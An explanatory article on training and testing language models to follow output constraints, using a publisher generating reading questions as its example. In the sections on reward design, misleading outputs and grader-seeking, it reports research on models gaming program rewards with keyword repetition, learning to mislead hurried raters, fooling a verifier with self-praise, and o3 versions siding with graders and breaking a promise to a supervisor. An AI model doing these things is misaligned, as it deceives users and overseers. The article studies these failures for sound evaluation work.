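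Suppose teachers preferred an 80-word question to a 45-word one. The first new example adds a limit of 90 words, which both questions meet, and keeps the teachers' preference. The second adds a random limit between 45 and 80 words, say 60, and the shorter question becomes the chosen output because the longer one breaks the limit. DPO then trains the model on the new pairs and the originals. The labels combine the teachers' judgement of quality with a word count, so the teachers don't need to rate anything again when the limits are added.

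Models at the time often exceeded length limits. When the researchers set each limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it 49% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37%. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that models trained on length instructions exceeded limits far less often and did no worse on standard tasks. Their win rates with limits also improved, but any answer over the limit lost automatically, so the improvement partly reflects better adherence to the limits.

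Simple length limits are much less of a problem now. Frontier models score near the ceiling on IFEval, which includes length constraints, and a program can reward compliance directly. RLVR training by Pyatkin and colleagues raised Tulu 3's score on those constraints from 68.6 to 89.3. Researchers are still working on harder cases. *LARFT* (2026) evaluates models on targets of up to several thousand words. One of its tests penalizes text that is too short more heavily than text that is too long, which may suit reports but is the wrong incentive for a 60-word limit.

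### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the task

A word counter doesn't have a reward model's biases, but it doesn't measure whether the words answer the question. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of what can happen when a program supplies the whole reward. The task is to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its daily profit, in a response with at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview", and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model repeats the required words in bold over and over and doesn't solve the problem.

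That is an extreme case, but the training also made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to general requests with a reference model's, the Tulu 3 model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Length limits can't explain the fall, because only three of the benchmark's 805 requests originally included one, according to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*. Scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by about 2 points or less. The training seems to have mostly harmed the model's answers to open-ended requests, which those tests don't measure.

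Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the constrained requests without showing it the constraints, and it rated the model's answers lower after training than before. This is weaker evidence, because a constraint can make even the best possible answer look odd. For example, one of their requests requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and a judge that hasn't been shown this constraint will naturally mark the answer down.

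Their remedy was to combine the program's reward with a general reward model's verdict. If $V$ is the program's reward and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. The reward model has no effect on an output that fails the program's check, so good writing can't make up for a broken constraint. Using a threshold instead of the raw score also limits how much the model can gain by scoring highly on the reward model.

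Suppose the eel request has one verifiable constraint, and the model writes four questions. The push here is the reward minus the group's average:

| Question | Program's reward | Push | Combined reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the constraint, good question | 1 | +0.5 | 2 | +1.375 |
| Meets the constraint, nonsense | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Breaks the constraint, good question | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.625 |
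| Breaks the constraint, nonsense | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.625 |

With the program's reward alone, training encourages compliant nonsense as strongly as a good question. The combined reward discourages the nonsense slightly, but only because the group contains a better response. Without the first question, the nonsense would have the highest reward and training would encourage it, which is another reason to run SFT first.

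The combined reward restored most of the lost quality but gave up much of the gain in adherence:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the DPO model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program's reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Combined reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

This isn't a controlled comparison. For example, the run with the combined reward used 8 outputs per request instead of the usual 16, so the reward may not have caused all of the lost adherence. The publisher could also replace the general reward model, which wasn't trained specifically to judge reading questions, with one trained on teachers' marks for whether a question is usable. That should conflict less with the constraints.

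### Changes that nobody requested

A model can meet a constraint and change something else in the process. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects by having models rewrite texts. Formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. The four scores place a text at a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request such as "make this harder to read" specifies a direction and a distance.

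Let $z_0$ be the original text's position, $z^*$ the requested position and $\hat{z}$ the position of the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance from $\hat{z}$ to $z^*$. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat{z})_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat{z})_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}.$$

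Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or undershot, relative to the size of the requested change. Orthogonality is how much of the model's actual change was off the requested direction, from 0 (none, the ideal) to 1 (all of it).

For example, a teacher has a passage with a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and wants to raise the difficulty to 0.6 without changing anything else. The rewrite has a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6. The requested change in difficulty was 0.3 and the rewrite fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The text moved 0.2 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, a total distance of 0.28, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

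Llama 3.3 70B, the best Llama model, had the lowest median orthogonality in its family, at 0.718, so it typically moved about as far off the requested direction as along it. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing positions at random. Larger models were better at judging the size of a change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, while orthogonality barely improved. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed similar trends.

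Most requests in this test named three of the four attributes, and a rewrite that changes those three in the wrong proportions also counts as off-direction, so not all of the off-direction change is in attributes that nobody mentioned. The clearest evidence of a side effect comes from requests that named only one of two attributes. When asked to make a text harder to read, without mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal. Hard texts are often formal, so the model may have learned to treat the two as one property. It did worse when a request went against that pattern. Its median error was 0.535 for requests such as "harder to read but less formal", compared with 0.404 for requests to move both attributes in the same direction.

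Telling the model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error helped, but doubling the number of rewrites lowered the median error by at most 0.031 each time.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B, with only difficulty and formality in play. The reward came from the formulas, not from people. On new texts, with one attribute requested at a time, the averages were:

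| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 rewrites | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

On average, training on the full error fixed most of the miscalibration but none of the side effects. But the untrained model's low orthogonality is partly misleading, because the model copied 13% of the texts unchanged, and a copy has no side effects. It stopped copying after training. The third row shows a risk for the publisher, since a reward that measures only the requested attribute can improve control over it while making side effects much worse.

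The researchers also report that training made the model equally good at keeping the two attributes apart whether a request followed the usual pattern or went against it. The gap in orthogonality scores, where lower is better, shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because the model got worse on requests that followed the pattern. Its score on those rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while its score on the others improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

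When the publisher asks for harder questions, the model will probably also use harder language. Pupils would then fail because they don't know a word rather than because they can't make the inference. A program can flag questions whose readability or length shifts with the requested difficulty, and the reward can penalize the shift. The training data should also include hard questions in plain words and easy questions in formal ones.

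### Outputs that mislead people

Having people judge every output wouldn't prevent all of these failures, because training can also reinforce outputs that people approve by mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with a standard RLHF process and gave people a few minutes per output to decide whether it was correct. After training, the outputs were more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24 percentage points on a reading-comprehension task and 18 on a programming task.

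Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but if a rater sometimes accepts a wrong answer because the argument for it sounds good, training makes that kind of argument more common. This is much less of a problem for constraints that a rater can check at a glance, such as having four answer options. But a hurried teacher could easily approve a question labeled "requires combining paragraphs 2 and 4" even if paragraph 2 states the answer.

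The publisher can make such mistakes less likely by changing the teachers' task. Teachers could see the question without the answer key or any explanation, answer it from the passage, and mark the sentences they needed. The sentences they mark would then depend on what the question requires. This takes longer than a pass-or-fail judgement, so it may be practical only for a sample.

### Learning what the grader rewards

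A model might also start acting on its beliefs about how its outputs are scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a "grader" rewards even numbers. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

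Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Telling a model what the grader prefers isn't a reliable test, since the model may recognize it as a test.

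The researchers used fine-tuning to change the model's beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos saying that graders reward one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then write code in different styles, each matching the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model gives more weight to the grader than to users.

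Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3 saved during one training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed little.

The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then couldn't finish without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that graders reward finishing the task and leadership wants honesty. When those preferences were swapped, it broke it 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

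These results are only indirect evidence about ordinary output constraints. A user might specify a style of quotation marks, but in these experiments the request didn't mention a style, and the documents described what users like in general. An explicit instruction is much stronger evidence of what the user wants, so it might have more influence. The odd-number example does include an explicit instruction, but the researchers selected it as an illustration. The results also come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. A publisher that fine-tunes a small model on reading questions may never see anything similar.

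The risk is greatest for judged constraints, where the grader and the teacher are most likely to disagree. When the constraint is a word limit, trying to satisfy the grader usually produces the same question as trying to satisfy the teacher, but it doesn't if an AI judge mistakes rare vocabulary for difficulty. More training with the same judge won't correct this, because a model that predicts the judge's ratings well already receives a high reward. The publisher should keep information about scoring out of its prompts and run its final tests on requests that resemble teachers' real ones, using judges that weren't involved in training.

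## Failure on new constraints, and how to test for it

A model can do well on every kind of request its training covered and still fail when a teacher asks for something slightly different, such as a new constraint, a word limit lower than any in training, or questions about a poem in Spanish. To test for this, the publisher has to keep some kinds of request out of training and test the model on those. This is called a held-out test, and each kind of difference needs a separate one.

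### New types of constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to measure how well models handle unfamiliar constraints. It has 58 types of constraint, none of which are among IFEval's 25 or the 29 that the researchers wrote for training. Some came from people who use language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The researchers added the constraints to unreleased requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its request.

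Reinforcement learning with rewards computed by programs raised a Tulu 3 model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Part of the gap is because IFBench is harder, but training also removed 59% of the model's failures on IFEval and only 26% on IFBench. A fair amount of what the model learned carried over to new types of constraint, but by this measure it improved much less on them than on the types it had practised.

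Even 26% may overstate how well training carries over to new constraints, because the new types are partly related to the training. The researchers wrote their 29 training types to teach basic skills such as counting, copying and formatting, and IFBench tests the same skills. Goldstein and colleagues treat IFBench as similar to the training data, IFTrain. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain and, separately, on their own LIFT-Train, which contains requests for documents with constraints on each section.

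| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set raised scores on the tests that resemble it and barely changed the others. People wrote the requests and criteria in AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, so these tests are probably the closest to what a teacher would ask for, and neither training set changed their scores by more than 2 points. The small drops after IFTrain may be due to shorter answers, since the median answer to validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and very short answers tend to leave things out. The reward came from programs for IFTrain and from programs and an AI judge for LIFT-Train, so the experiment doesn't show whether human labels would transfer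 better.

The best models now score far higher on IFBench than in 2025, when GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. On IFEval, the ranking site LLM Stats listed Qwen3.5-27B first in June 2026, with 95.0%.

Some of this progress is probably real generalization, but it's hard to say how much. IFBench and its matching training data are public, so developers can train models for it. Xu and colleagues (2026) used a different set of awkward constraints, and even the best model fully satisfied fewer than half of the requests. The publisher therefore can't use a high score on a public benchmark to predict much about how a model will handle constraints that its own teachers invent.

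The publisher can make a private version of the same test. It might train on difficulty, question type, length and number of options, and hold out constraints such as "every wrong option must use a word from the passage" and "the answer must depend on the last paragraph". It should choose the held-out constraints before anyone looks at the model's outputs, or it may pick ones the model already handles.

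### New values, categories and combinations

Models can do worse on a constraint type they were trained on when its values fall outside the training range. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the same constraint types as IFEval but with values from a different range. For example, the maximum number of sentences might be set between 20 and 40 in training requests but between 1 and 20 in test requests. These models did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better.

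This doesn't necessarily mean the models had memorized particular numbers. Most answers have fewer than 20 sentences, so a limit of 30 would rarely affect the reward, and a model could meet it without learning to count. The publisher would have the same problem if it trained on a limit of 100 words when its questions usually have 40. Training values need to be tight enough that the model sometimes fails.

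The publisher could train the model on limits of 30 to 45 and 55 to 80 words, then test it on 50, which falls between those ranges, and 20, which falls below them. Difficulty needs to be tested the same way, because GPT-4o's trouble with B1 essays shows that a model can miss a middle level even when it does well on the levels on either side.

Pyatkin and colleagues also removed categories of constraint from training, one at a time. IFEval scores fell most without the length or keyword constraints. Removing the constraints on letter case or format left the score almost unchanged, at around 89.7.

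The model's starting point probably explains much of this pattern. Before training, it already scored 94.2 on format and 82.9 on case, compared with 79.3 on keywords and 68.6 on length. Leaving a category out of training makes little difference if the model is already good at it. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that formatting skills transfer well from other constraints, and the publisher should hold out categories where its model still has room to improve.

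New requests may also combine constraints in ways that training did not. For example, a teacher may ask for a hard question in plain words when training only paired "hard" with academic language. Training on several constraints at once seems to help. Pyatkin and colleagues attached up to six constraints to each training request, and found that training with up to five or six gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval requests have at most three constraints and IFBench requests at most two.

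Kim and colleagues got a different result with DPO: models trained on six-constraint requests generally did worse than those trained on four. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because every request in the DPO experiment had the full number of constraints, while the reinforcement learning runs mixed simple requests with complex ones and rewarded each constraint the model met. Mixing simple and complex requests is probably the safer choice for the publisher.

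Suppose the publisher offers three difficulty levels, four question types and three word limits, which makes 36 combinations. To test whether the model can combine constraints, the publisher can leave six combinations out of training while making sure that every level, type and limit still appears in the other 30. If the model then fails on the six but does well on the rest, it has learned the constraints separately without learning to combine them. To see where adherence drops, Jiang and colleagues start with a plain request and add one constraint at a time, up to five. Some of their sequences mix categories, such as content and format.

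The layout of a request also matters. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B either on constraints attached to individual sections of a document or on constraints on the whole response, then tested each model on the other kind. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Section constraints | Whole-response constraints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.691 | 0.604 |
| Whole-response only | 0.798 | – |
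| Section only | – | 0.805 |
| Both | 0.919 | 0.896 |

Training only on whole-response constraints gave a little under half the gain on section constraints that training on both types gave. Training only on section constraints gave about two-thirds of the corresponding gain on whole-response constraints. The total amount of data was the same, so the publisher could gain a lot just by varying how its training requests are written.

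### Long conversations

A teacher may ask for ten questions in one conversation and mention the level only in the first message. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) tested whether models keep to a level stated at the start. They prompted four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to tutor a Spanish learner at A1, B1 or C1. The prompt named the level and gave the CEFR's short description of it. The researchers didn't fine-tune the models on feedback about difficulty, so their results are about prompting.

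The same language model also played the student, with a separate chat history, and always began with "Hola". Each of the four models held 30 nine-turn conversations at each level, 360 in total. Programs then scored the tutor's messages with Spanish readability formulas, on which easier text scores higher.

On average, the levels came out in the right order. With the Fernández Huerta formula, B1 messages scored 4 to 9 points lower than A1 messages, depending on the model, and C1 messages 12 to 17 points lower. But as the conversations went on, the levels moved closer together and messages became longer and harder to read, so a beginner who started with suitable text would have received gradually harder messages.

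The evidence for this drift is weaker than the evidence that the levels differed. The statistical tests pooled all nine turns, so they confirm the order of the levels but don't test whether the gaps narrowed, which is seen only in charts of the averages. Another weakness is that the simulated student's prompt didn't give it a level. A real beginner writes beginner's Spanish, which might help keep the tutor's messages simple. The researchers don't expect human students to make much difference, since earlier work with real users' messages also found that models struggle to follow initial instructions over a conversation.

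Larger models have had trouble with instructions from earlier messages too. In tests by He and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro met every criterion on 83.4% of single requests with six or more instructions, but on 73.3% of requests that depended on earlier messages. GPT-5 scored 86.9% and 73.9%. The conversations had fewer criteria on average (6.1, compared with 7.4), so the number of constraints doesn't explain the drop. Both models are from 2025, though, and the annotators kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

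Training on conversations can help, but it can also make a model worse at single requests. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on single requests, on conversations, or on a mixture. In the conversations, the user set a task, the assistant answered, and the user asked for a rewrite that met a constraint.

| Training data | IFEval types, single | IFBench types, single | IFEval types, conversation | IFBench types, conversation |
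|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Conversations | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mixture | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

The mixture had the best results on unseen constraint types in both settings. Training only on conversations improved the practised types in conversation by 5 points, but did worse in the other three columns. (The paper's text says that it mostly improved IFBench results in conversations, but the table shows a small drop for this model.)

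These conversations are too short to show whether a constraint lasts for ten questions. The publisher can test that by stating the level once, asking for ten questions and comparing the first with the tenth. It should also run a version in which every message repeats the level. If that version stays on target, the software can add the level to each message, and more training is unnecessary.

### New subjects, languages and people

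Evidence on new subjects, languages and people is thinner, and most of it isn't about constraints. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with SFT on summarization and instruction following. RLHF generalized better to new inputs, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. It also made outputs much less diverse.

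This is a good reason to prefer RLHF when teachers will use the model on unfamiliar passages. But the study measured the general quality of outputs, so it doesn't show that adherence to a particular constraint transfers. The loss of diversity could also matter, for example to a publisher that needs 20 different questions on one passage.

More recent evidence comes from the verifier that He and colleagues trained on experts' verdicts. After they used it to train Llama 4 Maverick, the model's score rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a conversation benchmark that wasn't part of the training. The gain is encouraging because the training signal came partly from people, but it amounts to only about eight of the benchmark's 273 prompts and could be due to chance.

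To test the model on a new subject, the publisher should hold out all the passages on that subject. If the publisher splits the data by question instead, questions about the same eel passage can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model may do well just because it was trained on that passage.

In a new language, a model can fail to follow constraints and an automatic check can stop being valid. In the Spanish study, the prompt told the tutors to keep everything in Spanish, but Gemma and Llama sometimes added English, mainly for beginners, and Qwen occasionally switched to Chinese. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan had the models write those messages again, so the published scores exclude these failures. The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses weights meant for English, so a "grade 6" limit would have no clear meaning for Spanish text, and the check may need replacing.

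Researchers have built tests for some of these differences. According to *SEIF* (2026), Multi-IF extends constraint tests to conversations in several languages. AgentIF tests AI agents on 707 instructions from 50 real applications, and the instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The publisher could not use either test to find out whether a question suits a particular group of pupils.

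Generalising to new raters is a different problem from generalising to new learners. Labellers who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data preferred its outputs about as often as the original labellers did, which suggests that general preferences transfer well between similar people. Judgements of difficulty may transfer less well, because teachers have different pupils in mind. The publisher can check this by having teachers who labelled none of the training data mark the test questions.

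The same question can stop meeting the constraint when it is given to new learners, even though the model hasn't changed. If the publisher sells the model to a school where the typical pupil has a Rasch ability of 1 instead of 0, the chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly rises from 27% to 50%, and the question no longer meets the publisher's definition of hard. The remedy is to specify the audience in the request and test a sample of questions on the new pupils.

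### Why adherence fails to carry over

One explanation is that the model has learned templates, which connect particular phrases and numbers with particular kinds of output, without learning the general rule. The results on value ranges and request layouts fit this explanation best, because the model was better at the same sort of constraint when training had covered that range or layout. When Pyatkin and colleagues added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's constraint types to their 29 training types, adding more raised the IFEval score but had much less effect on the IFBench score. The publisher can check for templates by rewording a practised constraint. If the model obeys "at most 60 words" but not "keep it under 60 words", it has learned the phrase rather than the general rule.

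Another explanation, which applies only to judged constraints, is that the judge or reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. This can't explain the gap between IFEval and IFBench, since programs checked the constraints in both training and testing. But He and colleagues saw it early in their experiments, when the trained model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses and the verifier gave those responses high scores. Training the verifier on experts' verdicts and adding a criterion against such self-praise both made it more resistant. The publisher should test for this problem by comparing its judge's verdicts with teachers' on the held-out constraints specifically.

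The model may also lack a skill that the new constraint requires. After training, the Tulu 3 model scored 64.3 on IFBench's format constraints, but only 48.1 on constraints about words and 36.7 on constraints about sentences. Reasoning before answering seems to help. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the original Llama 3.1 8B, which Tulu 3 is built on, to reason first. It scored lower than the Tulu 3 model on IFEval (88.2 against 92.2) but higher on IFBench (54.1 against 44.6). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models had different training beforehand, and Tulu 3's earlier stages had already trained it on IFEval's constraint types.

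A model can also fail to use a skill it has. After training only on single requests, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct met IFBench constraints 45.9% of the time when they came with the task, but 71.7% of the time when it was rewriting an existing answer. It may have been able to meet many of the constraints, but not while also working out what to write. The version trained from the base model didn't show this pattern (55.8% and 50.0%), so the publisher would need to test its own model.

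One way to tell these cases apart is to sample many outputs. A model that meets a new constraint on 5% of attempts would fail 50 independent attempts in a row only about 8% of the time. No successes in 50 attempts, spread over several passages, therefore suggests that the skill is missing or nearly so. If a few attempts succeed, training can reinforce them.

### An acceptance test

Suppose the publisher has fine-tuned its model on teachers' judgements and wants to know whether to release the new version. It prepares 200 requests with constraint types from training and 200 with held-out types. The old and new versions answer all 400, and teachers mark each output without knowing which version wrote it. Adherence rises from 80% to 90% on the training types and from 60% to 62% on the held-out types.

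If the two versions had answered separate random samples of requests, the 95% interval for each change would be

$$(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}{n} + \frac{p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})}{n}}.$$

With $n = 200$, this gives 10 ± 7 points for the seen types and 2 ± 10 for the unseen ones. The seen types clearly improved, but the change on the unseen types could be anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 12.

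But both versions answered the same requests, so this formula allows for a kind of luck that can't have occurred, in which one version happens to get easier requests. A paired analysis removes it. Most requests tell the publisher nothing about the change, because both versions passed or both failed. What matters is $b$, the number of requests that only the new version passed, and $c$, the number that only the old version passed:

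$$\frac{b - c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The percentages alone don't determine $b$ and $c$. With some plausible values, the results might be:

| Constraint types | Only new passed ($b$) | Only old passed ($c$) | Change | Interval, independent samples | Interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 26 | 6 | +10 | 3 to 17 | 5 to 15 |
| Unseen | 14 | 10 | +2 | −8 to 12 | −3 to 7 |

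Pairing halves the width of the interval for the unseen types without extra work, but the interval still includes zero. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would happen by chance about 54% of the time.

In the paired results, the model gained 8 points more on seen types than on unseen ones, with an interval of about 1 to 15. (Without pairing, the interval would be −4 to 20.) So the publisher has some evidence that the improvement doesn't fully carry over, but can't tell whether the unseen types improved at all.

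About 1,150 unseen requests would narrow the interval for the second result to ±2 points, if 12% of requests again change between pass and fail from one version to the other. With that sample, a true gain of 2 points would have only a 50% chance of showing up as significant. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,350 requests if both versions are tested on the same ones, or about 9,300 for each version if they are tested on different ones.

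That is a lot of marking to confirm a gain that few teachers would notice. It would be better to decide in advance what size of gain would matter. If only gains of more than 5 points matter, about 510 paired requests would give an interval of ±3 points. If the estimate stayed at 2, the interval would run from −1 to 5, and the publisher could conclude that any improvement is too small to matter without finding out whether it is exactly zero.

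All of these numbers assume that each request is an independent test, which is unlikely if the 200 unseen requests use only a few constraint types. If the new version gets worse at one type, it may fail on every request of that type. With $k$ requests per type and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

If results on requests of the same constraint type have a correlation of 0.1, 200 requests split evenly across 10 types give about as much information as 69 independent requests. Split evenly across 50 types, they give about as much as 154. The publisher should therefore write many different constraints with a few requests each, as in IFBench, where 300 requests cover 58 types.

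Outputs also vary between attempts, so a model will pass some requests on one attempt and fail them on another by chance. Goldstein and colleagues had models answer each test request eight times and averaged the scores. This takes little work when a program can check the constraint. When measuring difficulty, teachers' time is usually better spent on more requests than on more outputs for the same requests.

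### Acting on the result

The new version failed on 38% of the unseen requests, or 76 outputs. Reading those outputs will help the publisher more than a narrower confidence interval would, because what to do next depends on why they failed.

A second group of teachers should mark the 76 outputs first, mixed with some that passed. If the two groups often disagree, the problem is the definition, and more feedback won't fix it. The publisher could replace a vague constraint such as "encourages reflection" with something visible, such as "asks the pupil to compare two events in the passage", and rerun the test before changing the model.

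More feedback makes sense if teachers agree about the failures and the model sometimes succeeds. The new judgements should cover more types, values and combinations of constraints, since more examples of familiar ones would mostly raise the score that is already at 90%. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) supports prioritizing coverage. Training on a smaller, better set of examples improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set consistently did better on IFEval. Reinforcement learning on a varied set of constraints can work with fairly little data. Huang and colleagues raised Qwen-3-8B's IFBench score by almost 9 points using 3,798 IFTrain prompts and a reward computed by a program.

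Once the publisher trains on a held-out constraint, that constraint can no longer test generalization. The publisher then needs new constraints to test the next version, so it's worth writing more than the first test requires and keeping some back. The publisher also needs new ones if it repeatedly uses the same test to choose between versions, because it will eventually pick a version that happens to suit those 200 requests.

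If the model almost never satisfies a constraint, or the constraint depends on pupils the publisher hasn't tested, a person should keep checking the outputs. At 62% adherence, a teacher has to read about 1.6 questions on average to find one that complies. That is acceptable for building a question bank, but not for a tool that gives questions directly to pupils. The publisher could release the new version for the seen constraints, where there is good evidence of improvement, and have the software flag requests with unfamiliar constraints for review.
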